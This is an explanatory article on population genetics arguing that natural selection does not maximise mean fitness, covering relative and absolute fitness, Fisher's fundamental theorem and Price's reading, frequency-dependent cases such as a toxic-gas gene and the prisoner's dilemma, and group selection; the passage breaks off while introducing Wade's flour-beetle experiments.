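# Natural selection as a process that does not optimise: relative advantage, stable equilibria and evolution toward extinction

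## What selection compares: relative and absolute fitness

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common or rarer in a population because their carriers leave different numbers of surviving offspring. Most population geneticists, who use mathematics to study how a population's make-up changes from one generation to the next, doubt that selection maximises fitness, though ecology textbooks often describe it that way. Part of the problem with that description is that "fitness" has two meanings, and a trait can do well by one and badly by the other.

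A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to offspring. Many genes exist in several versions, called alleles, though biologists often say "gene" when they mean one allele. An allele's frequency is its share of the population or of the gene pool. If 200 of 1,000 bacteria carry an allele, its frequency is 0.2. An allele that has replaced all other versions of the gene has reached fixation.

The absolute fitness of a type is the average number of surviving offspring that one of its carriers leaves. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, count it over one complete life cycle, so it covers both survival and reproduction. Mean fitness is the average of absolute fitness across the population. The population grows from one generation to the next when mean fitness is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Relative fitness is a type's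 absolute fitness divided by mean fitness.

### The frequency rule

The arithmetic is easiest for organisms that copy themselves without sex. Take N individuals, of which a share p carries version A of a gene while the rest carry version B. Carriers of A leave W_A surviving offspring each, on average, and carriers of B leave W_B. The next generation then holds N·p·W_A carriers of A and N·(1 − p)·W_B carriers of B. Together they number N·W_mean, where

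W_mean = p·W_A + (1 − p)·W_B.

Dividing the carriers of A by this total gives their new share, p′. N drops out:

p′ = p·W_A / W_mean.

A becomes more common whenever W_A is above the mean, that is, whenever its relative fitness is above 1.

Suppose p is 0.2, W_A is 1.1 and W_B is 1. Mean fitness is 1.02, and A's share rises from 0.2 to 0.22/1.02, or about 0.216. If bad weather halves everyone's number of offspring, the fitnesses fall to 0.55 and 0.5 and the mean to 0.51, but A's share still rises to 0.216. Multiplying everyone's fitness by the same number doesn't affect how the frequencies change. It does affect population size, since the first population grows by 2% a generation while the second loses nearly half its members.

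The distinction matters to conservation biologists, some of whom use gene frequencies to forecast how populations will cope with a changing climate. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, which tests one such method, acknowledges that its simulations used only relative fitness. It notes that a new genotype can increase in frequency relative to its rival while the local population shrinks because both have low absolute fitness.

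Average relative fitness, weighted by each type's share of the population, is always 1. Frank (2017), in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, explains that multiplying a type's relative fitness by its current share gives its share in the next generation, and these new shares sum to 1. Selection therefore cannot raise average relative fitness, and any average it does raise must be of some other quantity.

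The continuous-time version of the rule is the replicator equation, which Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives in a few lines. Let P_i be the number of individuals of type i, and let that number grow at the rate f_i·P_i, where f_i may depend on how many individuals of every type there are. Differentiating the share p_i = P_i / (sum of all P_j) gives

dp_i/dt = (f_i − f_mean)·p_i.

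A type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the mean fitness. Fitness is now a growth rate per head, so the break-even point is 0 instead of 1, and adding the same amount to every type's rate does not affect any type's share.

Relative advantage also determines how fast a gene spreads. Each generation multiplies the odds of carrying A, p/(1 − p), by W_A/W_B. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, estimates the number of generations to fixation as roughly 2 ln(N)/s, where N is the population size and s is the advantage. By this formula, a gene with a 3% advantage in a population of 100,000 needs about 768 generations, if it spreads at all. The formula that Smith and colleagues give for the simplest model with one gene copy per organism yields a figure closer to 570. Neither formula shows whether the population is better off at the end.

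### The toxic gas gene

A thought experiment from the AI alignment literature shows how a gene can raise its carriers' relative fitness while lowering their absolute fitness. Carriers of the gene release a gas that makes breathing harder for everyone, but slightly less so for the carriers. The thought experiment was devised to make a point about learning systems that weigh rival hypotheses.

Suppose carriers make up a share p of the population and non-carriers leave 1.2 − 0.5p offspring each, so the gas harms them more as carriers become more common. Carriers leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, whatever p is, so the odds of carrying the gene grow by a factor of 1.05 every generation. For carriers to go from 1% of the population (odds of 1 to 99) to 99% (odds of 99 to 1), the odds have to grow 9,801-fold, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188 generations.

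| Generation | Carriers' share | Non-carrier's offspring | Carrier's offspring | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.195 | 1.255 | 1.196 |
| 72 | 25% | 1.075 | 1.129 | 1.088 |
| 94 | 50% | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.974 |
| 117 | 75% | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.856 |
| 188 | 99% | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

Mean fitness is (1.2 − 0.5p)(1 + 0.05p). It starts at 1.2, drops below 1 when carriers make up about 44% of the population, around generation 90, and ends at 0.735 when the gene is fixed. At that rate, a population of a million falls to one individual in about 45 generations.

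Carriers of the gene leave more offspring than non-carriers, however common the gene becomes. One extra carrier in a population of a million pollutes the air only slightly, and the pollution reduces the offspring of carriers and non-carriers by the same proportion, so it does not affect their relative fitness. Once the gene is fixed, selection also prevents its loss. A mutant without it would leave 0.70 offspring while its neighbours left 0.735, although a whole population of such mutants would leave 1.2 each.

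### When the two measures agree

If the example had no gas but carriers kept their 5% advantage, non-carriers would always leave 1.2 offspring and carriers 1.26. The gene would take the same 188 generations to spread, with the same frequency in each, and mean fitness would rise from 1.2 to 1.26. Mean fitness rises here, as in the ordinary picture of adaptation, because the number of offspring an individual leaves doesn't depend on who else is in the population.

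Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give the general formula. As A spreads, mean fitness changes at a rate (per unit of p) that is the sum of two terms:

- the difference between the types, W_A − W_B;
- the average change that A's spread makes to the fitness of individuals of both types.

For the first few carriers of the gas gene, the difference between the types is +0.06 and the average change is −0.5. Only the difference determines whether A spreads. R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem concerns only this difference, although many biologists took it to guarantee that mean fitness would rise.

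If each type's fitness is constant, the average change is zero, and a type that spreads because of its higher relative fitness also raises mean fitness. Otherwise selection is frequency-dependent: a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are, and mean fitness may rise or fall. Selection also doesn't favour a gene that helps every type equally. A gene that cleaned the air, and so raised everyone's number of offspring by 20%, would gain no advantage over its rivals, because the 20% cancels out of relative fitness, as the effect of bad weather did.

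The damage can also fall entirely on A's own carriers. In a second case from Svensson and Connallon, A's carriers interfere with one another, while B's carriers are unaffected. With illustrative numbers that fit their model, A leaves 1.2 − 0.4p offspring, where p is A's share of the population, and B always leaves 1.08. A has the advantage while it is rare and spreads until it makes up 30% of the population. At that point, crowding among A's carriers has cancelled the advantage, and both types leave 1.08. Mean fitness rises to 1.089 when A is at 15%, then falls back to 1.08, its value before A appeared.

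### If the population changes size

The forum post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* raised the question of whether selection really depends on relative fitness, or whether using relative fitness is only a habit of biologists who study sexual species. A commenter replied that the original derivations used absolute fitness, and that when population size is constant, relative fitness is just a rescaling of absolute fitness.

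The reply is right about constant populations. If every generation is as large as the last, mean absolute fitness is 1, so relative and absolute fitness are equal. But in many models, the population is constant only because the modeller assumes it is. Smith and colleagues explain that a model that starts from relative fitness takes its population size from outside, so the population never declines, however low absolute fitness drops. Such a model would use only the gas gene's fitness ratio of 1.05, so the gene would spread while the population stayed the same size.

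The frequency rule does not need a constant population, because N cancelled in the derivation without any assumption about the next generation's size. The derivation did not assume sexual reproduction either, so the shares of competing bacteria also follow relative fitness. The post is right that counts are more basic than shares, because one can calculate relative fitness from absolute fitness but not the other way round.

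Once population size can vary, relative fitness alone cannot predict that size. It can also fail to predict the fate of a new mutant, which may die out by chance while it is still rare. J. B. S. Haldane showed that in a population of constant size, a mutant with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of escaping that fate, or roughly 10% for an advantage of 5%. But the first carrier of the gas gene appears in a growing population and leaves 1.26 offspring on average. If offspring numbers follow a Poisson distribution, as Haldane assumed, its line has about a 38% chance of surviving, even though its advantage over its neighbours is the same 5%.

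Crowding may also change the ratio between two types' fitnesses as the population grows or shrinks, and it can hide the harm selection does. Svensson and Connallon set out a model, originally Peter Smouse's, in which every individual slows the growth of both its own type and the rival type. Suppose both types grow at the same rate when uncrowded, but B alone would level off at 1,000 individuals and A alone at 500. Suppose also that each A individual slows B's growth three times as much as a B individual does, while each B individual slows A's growth only half as much as it slows B's. A then invades and replaces B, and the population halves. Mean fitness is at replacement level before the takeover and returns to it afterwards, as it must in any population of stable size, so the harm is visible only in the number of individuals.

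The gas gene might end the same way. If the dose depended on the number of carriers per hectare instead of their share of the population, the air would clear as the population thinned, and the decline could stop at some smaller size. Whether a harmful gene shrinks a population or wipes it out therefore depends on ecological details that relative fitness leaves out.

### Three questions about optimising

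An optimiser, in the sense that matters for selection, is a process whose outcome one can find by maximising one fixed function over the available options. In arguments about evolution the word tends to run three questions together:

1. Does some quantity, such as mean fitness, rise along the way?
2. Does the end state maximise something?
3. Do individuals come to act as if they were maximising something, such as their own offspring?

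In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly separates claims about mean fitness from claims about individuals, and claims about the direction of change from claims about where change stops. These two distinctions give four possible principles, and Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of them entails any of the others.

For the gas gene, the answer to the first question is no if the quantity is mean fitness, which falls in every generation. The end state has the lowest mean fitness of all possible mixes. But the answer to the third question is yes, because each carrier at the end is doing as well as it can, given what its neighbours are doing.

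In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects its carrier, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease. In the standard model, selection stops changing the population when it reaches the mix of alleles with the highest mean fitness. Even then, some individuals are born with two copies, and many individuals are far less fit than those with one copy.

By the definition above, selection on the gas gene counts as an optimiser if one accepts a function that scores carriers 1.05 and non-carriers 1. That function correctly predicts which type will spread, but it has no term for the condition of the air.

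The self-crowding example is harder because the two types cannot be given fixed scores: A is the fitter type only while its share, p, is below 30%. Selection still stops at the peak of a function of p, namely 0.12p − 0.2p², but A's contribution to mean fitness is 0.12p − 0.4p². The two functions differ by the fitness that existing carriers of A lose as new carriers are added, and this loss does not affect whether a newcomer's line spreads.

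## Fisher, Wright and the claim that selection raises average fitness (1930 onward)

The argument that selection maximises mean fitness is strongest when organisms reproduce asexually, there is no mutation and each type's fitness is constant. Under those conditions mean fitness can never fall, and a few lines of algebra show how fast it rises.

Let type i make up a share p_i of the population and leave W_i surviving offspring per head. By the frequency rule, its share in the next generation is p_i·W_i / W_mean. The new mean fitness weights each type's fitness by its new share:

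W_mean′ = (Σ p_i·W_i²) / W_mean.

Subtracting the old mean gives

W_mean′ − W_mean = (Σ p_i·W_i² − W_mean²) / W_mean.

The bracket on the right is the average of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the average, which is the variance in fitness. So mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the earlier example, where 20% of a population leave 1.1 offspring and the rest leave 1, the variance is 0.0016, so mean fitness rises by about 0.0016 from 1.02.

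Because a variance cannot be negative, average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same formula and adds that the types left at the end are the fittest ones present at the start. It also states that the guarantee holds only if mutation is very rare. Within these limits selection is an optimiser, and one can predict where it ends by finding the type with the highest W.

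### Fisher's theorem and Wright's landscape

Fisher wanted a result that also covered sexual species, in which a child inherits half of each parent's genes. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), he stated that a species' fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. He called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

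Fisher used "genetic variance" in a narrow sense. He gave each allele a number, its average effect, chosen so that adding up the numbers for an individual's alleles predicts that individual's fitness as closely as possible. The genetic variance is the variance of these predictions, and it can be zero even when individuals differ greatly in fitness. The sickle-cell allele in a malarial region is an example. With invented fitnesses of 0.9 for people with no copy, 1 for one copy and 0.2 for two, selection stops changing the allele's frequency when it reaches one ninth. Some people are still five times as fit as others, but a copy of either allele is now, on average, in someone with a fitness of 0.911. Neither allele has an advantage, so the genetic variance is zero and the theorem correctly gives a rate of zero.

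In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright pictured selection as movement across a map on which every point is a possible mix of alleles and the height of the ground is the population's mean fitness. Selection alone moves the population uphill, faster where the slope is steeper, but only to the nearest peak, which may be a low one. Wright thought that populations escaped from low peaks partly by chance. In small, half-isolated groups, random changes in gene frequencies could carry a group down through a valley to the foot of a higher hill, and selection would then move it up that hill.

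Nearly everyone, including Wright, took Fisher's theorem to give the rate at which selection raises average fitness. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) documents from Fisher's later writings that he did not accept this reading. In 1941 Fisher complained that Wright's equation treated selection as though it were governed by the average condition of the species, when it acts on individuals. In 1958 he wrote that a quantity that never decreases "arises only in the special and restricted cases which Wright has chosen to consider". Neither man thought the other's equations were wrong. In Frank's view, they really disagreed about chance, since Fisher believed that fluctuating selection in large populations could have the effects that Wright attributed to random drift in small ones.

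According to Birch, the standard proofs that mean fitness rises and that stable equilibria are peaks of mean fitness assume one gene, random mating, a fixed fitness for each combination of alleles, and selection on survival only. If any of these assumptions fails, the results may fail too.

### How mean fitness can fall

J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in *The Causes of Evolution* (1932) that competition within a species can favour traits that help their bearers and harm the species. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard model of such a trait. In this game, each of two partners does better by not helping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if neither does.

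Suppose that each individual would leave 1 offspring if nobody helped, and that individuals meet in random pairs. Helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1 and increases the partner's by 3. If helpers make up a share x of the population, a helper leaves 1 − 1 + 3x = 3x offspring on average and a non-helper leaves 1 + 3x. Mean fitness is 1 + 2x, which is 3 when everyone helps and 1 when nobody does.

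Start with 1% non-helpers and apply the frequency rule:

| Generation | Helpers' share | Helper's offspring | Non-helper's offspring | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 3.97 | 2.98 |
| 5 | 95.8% | 2.87 | 3.87 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 83.0% | 2.49 | 3.49 | 2.66 |
| 14 | 51.9% | 1.56 | 2.56 | 2.04 |
| 17 | 13.6% | 0.41 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 19 | 0.5% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Non-helpers always leave one more offspring than helpers, so helpers become rarer every generation, and mean fitness falls as they do. A population that almost tripled each generation ends up barely replacing itself. On Wright's map, it has moved downhill to the lowest point. The variance formula does not apply because the fitnesses are not constant. The children of non-helpers meet fewer helpers than their parents did.

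According to Birch, Sacks showed in 1967 that when fitness depends on frequency, selection can also bring a population to a stable equilibrium at which mean fitness is at a minimum.

Mean fitness can also fall when no individual's fitness depends on other individuals. P. A. P. Moran showed this in 1964 with a model of two genes, in which recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, causes the fall. For example, in organisms with one copy of each gene, allele A might work well with B, and a with b. The matched combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, and the mismatched Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. The two genes lie on different chromosomes, so offspring inherit them independently.

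The population begins with equal numbers of AB and ab, all with a fitness of 1. Half of the random matings join an AB to an ab, and half of the offspring of those matings are mismatched, so mismatched individuals make up a quarter of the next generation and mean fitness drops to 0.875. It drops again, to 0.839, because mating breaks up good combinations faster than selection removes bad ones. It then levels off near 0.82 for as long as the alleles stay equally common. A small excess of AB would grow until AB took over and restored a mean of 1. In Moran's own model the population settled far from any peak, and he concluded in "On the non-existence of adaptive topographies" that Wright's landscape did not exist.

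### Price's reading of the theorem

Both cases would refute the fundamental theorem if it described the total change in mean fitness. The theorist George Price argued that it does not. In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (1972), he split the change into two parts:

- the selection term, which is the change that the new gene frequencies would cause if every allele kept its old average effect;
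- the environment term, which is the change that comes from shifts in the average effects themselves.

Frank writes this for a species with two copies of each gene, using q_j for the frequency of allele j, b_j for its average effect, Δ for the change over one generation and a prime for the new value:

ΔW_mean = 2 Σ Δq_j·b_j + 2 Σ q_j′·Δb_j.

Under the theorem, the selection term equals the genetic variance in fitness (divided by mean fitness if time is measured in generations). The theorem does not constrain the environment term. Fisher's "environment" included climate, crowding, other species and the frequencies of all the genes in the population, so an individual's rivals are part of its environment.

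The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the two terms. Each type produces exact copies of itself, so its fitness serves as the average effect. When half the population helps, mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 0.25, which gives a selection term of +0.125. The helpers' share then falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Everyone therefore meets fewer helpers and loses 3 × 0.125 = 0.375 offspring, which is the environment term. The two terms add up to −0.25, so mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.75. The theorem holds exactly in every generation as mean fitness declines.

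Price had good evidence that this was what Fisher meant. Just before stating the theorem, Fisher referred to the increase in fitness "due to all changes in gene ratio". He also wrote that a species' average fitness, which he measured as a growth rate, could not rise much above zero. Birch notes that Fisher himself constructed an example of an evolving population whose mean fitness declines. But Fisher mostly left out the words "due to natural selection" and trusted the reader to supply them. Price, who worked through all three of Fisher's publications on the theorem, said that one page held "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of". He suspected that the 1958 edition had added to the confusion by printing an old version of the derivation and its replacement one after the other.

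Warren Ewens gave a full proof of Fisher's theorem in 1989, and A. W. F. Edwards reviewed its history in 1994. Most mathematical population geneticists now accept that the theorem is true. *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* also argues that it is true if one uses Fisher's terms strictly as he defined them.

Why would anyone want a theorem about part of a change? Fisher thought the total was bound to be dull. A species cannot grow for ever, and one that keeps shrinking dies out, so over long periods its growth rate has to stay near zero. Whatever selection adds, something else must take away. Fisher expected much of the loss to come from other organisms: *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him as ranking the evolution of associated species above changes in climate. Ten pages after the theorem he put the whole balance into an equation:

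dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

M is the mean growth rate, W (here) the genetic variance in fitness, D the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and C a constant that sets the strength of crowding. If W and D stay constant, M settles at C·(W − D), so lasting improvement produces a steady rate of population growth rather than an ever-rising M. The balance is exact for relative fitness, whose average is always 1. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) shows that the environment term then equals minus the variance, so it completely cancels the gain from selection.

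Price was pleased to have rescued Fisher's theorem but disappointed by the result. On his reading, selection always improves a species for the conditions of a moment ago. Because conditions keep changing, mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". He hoped for a deeper result about fitness measured against a fixed standard.

### Is the selection term really due to selection?

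Birch rejects the view that this partial result reveals a tendency for selection always to push mean fitness upwards, with other forces sometimes pushing it down harder. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. The loss of 0.375 offspring is counted in the environment term, but the only change was that selection replaced helpers with non-helpers, so if selection caused the gain of 0.125, it also caused the loss.

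The philosopher Samir Okasha proposes a milder reading, in which the selection term is the effect of selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that where fitness depends on gene frequencies, selection cannot act without altering the environment in Fisher's sense, so the proposal only repeats that mean fitness rises when average effects stay the same. Ewens more modestly interprets the term as the part of the change in mean fitness that can be calculated without knowing who mates with whom. Calculating the rest of the change requires the mating pattern.

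The biologist Alan Grafen has been Fisher's most persistent defender. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), he says that Fisher was trying to express mathematically Darwin's argument that selection improves organisms, and that this requires separating selection's contribution from everything else. He observes that those who reject Fisher's way of doing this have not offered another. Frank argues similarly that selection acts at an instant, so the conditions at that instant are the natural standard for measuring its effect. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen uses a simple graph and numerical examples to argue, for readers who find the idea artificial, that Fisher's intuition was sound but poorly explained.

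Grafen's 2020 model shows why the separation is useful. The ideal value of some trait moves at a constant speed, as it might in a warming climate, and the population evolves toward it. Eventually the population follows at a fixed distance behind the ideal. From then on, the selection term adds to mean fitness exactly what the moving ideal subtracts. Selection keeps the population from falling further and further behind, but mean fitness stays constant, so someone who tracked only mean fitness might conclude that selection was doing nothing. The model also includes an effect that Fisher's term leaves out. Selection raises mean fitness by removing individuals at both extremes of the trait, and continuing mutation offsets this gain by spreading the population out again.

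This defence works well where the environment changes independently of selection, as the climate does in that model. It helps much less where selection itself causes the harm. In the moving-ideal model one can say that selection saves the population from a worse fate, but in the prisoner's dilemma the population would have been better off without selection. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* describes the significance of such theorems as "still unsettled". Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about what the theorems mean.

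### Organisms as maximising agents

Ecologists who speak of maximisation are often thinking of individual behaviour rather than mean fitness. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, then check whether real animals do it. Grafen seeks to justify this method from population genetics in a programme he calls Formal Darwinism. *The purpose of adaptation* shares this aim and treats Fisher's theorem as the formal foundation, but allows that organisms may only appear to pursue maximum fitness and need not achieve it.

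On one side of Grafen's argument stands an optimisation problem of the kind economists use: a set of feasible traits or behaviours, and a quantity to maximise, which is the individual's expected relative fitness. On the other stands the Price equation, an accounting rule that divides evolutionary change into selection and transmission. Two notions join them. There is scope for selection if some inherited score, real or hypothetical, would change its average in the next generation, as happens whenever individuals differ in fitness. There is potential for positive selection if a feasible trait would spread if it appeared. In 2002 Grafen proved four links, which Birch sets out:

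- If every individual behaves optimally, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all fall short of the optimum by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual behaves optimally.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents transmit their genes fairly, that all individuals face the same problem, and that no individual's fitness depends on what others do. In 2006 Grafen extended them to social behaviour by substituting inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives. Frequency dependence was harder to include. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current mix of traits as part of the shared environment, but then the best behaviour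 can change whenever the mix does.

Birch accepts the links as mathematics but objects that "neither scope nor potential" differs from a stable equilibrium, which is what ecologists need. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium, yet it has scope for selection because its members differ in fitness. A population can also have neither scope nor potential without being at a stable equilibrium. Suppose that every individual has one copy each of alleles A and B, and that this combination produces the best possible trait. Nobody could do better, so there is neither scope nor potential. But one round of random mating produces 25% AA, 50% AB and 25% BB, so half the population no longer has the best trait.

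Grafen discussed such cases before Birch did, and conceded that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". He still holds that we should expect something close to maximisation unless particular circumstances prevent it. A decent argument for this is that the obstacle in both of Birch's examples is a quirk of inheritance, which a new mutation could remove. An allele that protected against malaria in a single copy and did no harm in two would be one example. Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop at which each individual does the best it can given what the others do. Grafen cannot use this argument directly in his proofs, because they exclude mutation. Reaching the final stop also takes time, and only observation can show whether environments stay the same for long enough.

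Birch does not deny that many organisms are superbly fitted to their way of life, but he concludes that no theorem guarantees this in general. Biologists who find a trait close to its optimum therefore have reason to infer that conditions were unusually favourable while it evolved. Even if Grafen's programme succeeded, it wouldn't restore the older claim that selection raises average fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, as with the gas gene, individuals end up doing the best they can while mean fitness is at its minimum.

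### Selection that runs in circles

Grafen's third link gives the direction of change at each moment, but a population can follow such directions for ever without reaching an endpoint. This can happen when three types compete as in rock-paper-scissors, where each beats one rival and loses to the other. The best-known living example is the male side-blotched lizard, which has one of three throat colours, each with its own mating tactic. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that selection favoured each colour in turn.

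The simplest version uses the replicator equation. Let each type's growth rate be the share of the type it beats minus the share of the type that beats it:

- f_rock = p_scissors − p_paper
- f_paper = p_rock − p_scissors
- f_scissors = p_paper − p_rock

The average of these rates, weighted by the types' shares, is zero for every possible mix, so mean fitness never changes. The unweighted sum of the three rates is also zero, so the product of the three shares stays constant. A population that starts with all three types in unequal shares therefore moves around a closed loop. When rock is common, paper spreads, which then favours scissors, and the spread of scissors favours rock again.

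When a population cycles back to the mix of types it started from, any function of that mix must also return to its starting value, so it cannot rise all the way round the cycle. Roitershtein, Rastegar and colleagues (2019), in *Extinction scenarios in evolutionary processes*, prove that for any continuous selection rule of the replicator type there is still a function that never decreases. They present this as a general version of Fisher's principle. But the function must be constant along every cycle, and if the dynamics are chaotic over the whole range of mixes, it is constant everywhere and rules nothing out. They also say that their construction is too indirect for practical use. Mean fitness itself does rise in their models if any two types that meet always receive the same payoff as each other, but this is not true of rock-paper-scissors or the prisoner's dilemma.

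## Can selection between groups protect the whole? (1962 onward)

In a single well-mixed population, selection removes the helpers in a prisoner's dilemma, and mean fitness falls as they disappear. But most species live in many partly separate groups, and a healthier neighbouring group may take over the land of one that ruins itself. Selection between groups might then limit the damage that selection does within them.

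Until the 1960s many biologists assumed that animals behaved for the good of the species, and did not ask how such behaviour had spread. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards turned this assumption into a theory in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals keep their numbers below the level at which they would exhaust their food. He proposed that gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let them gauge how crowded they were, and that they bred less when numbers were high. In his account, groups that bred without restraint would strip their food supply and die out, and restrained groups would take their place.

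The problem with this theory is that an animal that keeps breeding while the rest of its group holds back leaves more offspring than they do, and eats the food they have saved. The ornithologist David Lack also had a simpler explanation for small broods. Birds that lay too many eggs cannot feed all the chicks, so a modest clutch may leave a pair with the most surviving young.

John Maynard Smith quantified the problem in 1964 with a model of mice living in haystacks. A single mated female founds each colony. Some mice are timid and others aggressive. Colonies of timid mice produce more young, but in any mixed haystack the aggressive mice take over completely. At the end of the season the mice scatter, mate at random and found new colonies. The founding pair carries four copies of the gene, so if the timid allele has frequency q, only a share q⁴ of haystacks stays timid. When q is one half,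 that is one haystack in sixteen, and the timid allele avoids declining only if a timid haystack sends out at least 15 times as many mice as an aggressive one. When q is one tenth, the ratio has to exceed 1,100. The assumption that aggressive mice always take over before dispersal is the least favourable one possible for timidity, which does better in versions of the model that relax it.

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams objected that a trait's benefit to a group does not show that selection between groups produced it. A herd of fast deer escapes wolves better than a herd of slow ones, but each deer's speed saves that deer, so the herd's success is a by-product. Williams proposed that biologists should assume the simplest form of selection that can explain a trait. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, points out that under this rule nobody may invoke group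 selection until every explanation at a lower level has failed. The rule is a way to choose between hypotheses and does not establish how strong selection between groups is. The near-equal numbers of sons and daughters in most species were more direct evidence against group selection, since groups with fewer males could grow faster.

### The Frodo gene

Yudkowsky's essay *Evolving to Extinction*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a hypothetical "Frodo gene" whose carrier sacrifices itself to save the species from extinction. If 10% of a population carry the gene, and a fifth of the carriers die averting a disaster that would have killed everyone, all the survivors benefit equally, whether or not they carry it. Like clean air in the gas example, this benefit does not change relative fitness, but the deaths lower the gene's relative fitness because only carriers die.

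The gene's share falls to 8.2%, and every further disaster cuts the odds of carrying it by another fifth. After 20 disasters, about one individual in 780 is a carrier, so a population of a few hundred probably has no carriers left to avert the next disaster.

The gene can spread only if it benefits carriers more often than non-carriers. That could happen if the species lived on several islands and each disaster struck one island. Islands without carriers would empty, and emigrants from islands with carriers could resettle them. The gene would still become less common on every island where it occurred, but it might become more common in the species as a whole.

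### Price's equation for groups

George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates these two effects, and extended it to nested groups in 1972. Let s_k be the share of all individuals that live in group k, z_k the share of helpers in that group, and W_k the group's mean fitness. In the next generation the overall share of helpers is

z_mean′ = (Σ s_k·W_k·z_k′) / W_mean.

Subtracting the old share and rearranging gives

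W_mean·Δz_mean = Cov(W_k, z_k) + E(W_k·Δz_k).

The covariance is the part of the change that comes from differences between groups, and it is positive when groups with more helpers grow faster. The second term is the average change in helpers' share within groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more. Both terms weight each group by its size.

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section will do as an example. A helper leaves 3x offspring and a non-helper 1 + 3x, where x is now the share of helpers in their own group. Take two groups of 100:

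| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers at the start | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per helper | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 |
| Helpers one generation later | 243 of 280 (86.8%) | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 246 of 400 (61.5%) |

The share of helpers falls within both groups but rises overall, because most helpers live in the faster-growing group. The between-group term is +0.32 and the within-group term is −0.09. Their sum, divided by the mean fitness of 2, gives the overall rise of 0.115.

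The gain is short-lived. If the two groups stay apart, helpers peak at about 73% of the total in the third generation and make up less than 4% by the tenth. By then group 1 contains almost everyone, so selection between groups has little difference left to act on, while selection within group 1 continues. Mixing ends the gain even sooner. If the 400 offspring of the first generation form two new groups with 61.5% helpers in each, the between-group term is zero and helpers fall back to 50.9% in one generation.

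In this game, helpers become more common overall only while more than a third of the total variation lies between groups. At the start, 64% does. But if each group first exchanged 30% of its members for a random sample of the whole population, helpers would make up 78% of one group and 22% of the other, the variation between groups would fall to 31% of the total, and helping would decline.

W. D. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold of one third. Hamilton showed in 1964 that helping spreads when its cost divided by its benefit is less than the relatedness between helper and recipient, and here the cost is 1 and the benefit 3. Maynard Smith introduced the term "kin selection" for this process, as an alternative to group selection. Goodnight argues that Hamilton's relatedness is, more generally, the proportion of variation that lies between groups. Kinship is one way to raise that proportion,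 since families differ from one another more than random groups do. If so, much of the dispute has been over which of two descriptions to use for the same arithmetic, though how often real groups pass the threshold still matters.

A positive between-group term doesn't show that group life matters, either. Herds with more fast deer grow faster, so the term is positive for them too, although no deer gains from its neighbours' speed. To try to separate the cases, Goodnight uses contextual analysis, a statistical method that relates each individual's fitness to its own trait and to its group's average. For the deer, the group's average has no effect once individual speed is accounted for. For the helpers, the effect of an individual's own helping is −1 and the effect of the group's average is +3. Bashey and Lively (2009) warn that such methods sometimes wrongly indicate group selection and cannot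 establish whether the population will evolve in response.

Most biologists doubted that wild groups would meet the conditions for group selection to work. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, it works best when groups are small, closely related and rarely exchange migrants, and when failed groups leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Groups also tend to outlast individuals, so there are fewer rounds of selection between groups than between individuals. University of Utah lecture notes give these arguments and add that detailed models support them, but that group selection was more potent in experiments with flour beetles than the models predict.

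### Beetles and hens

Michael Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and counted the adults every 37 days. In one treatment he used the largest populations to found the next set, and in another he used the smallest. In a control series no population replaced another, so selection could act only within populations.

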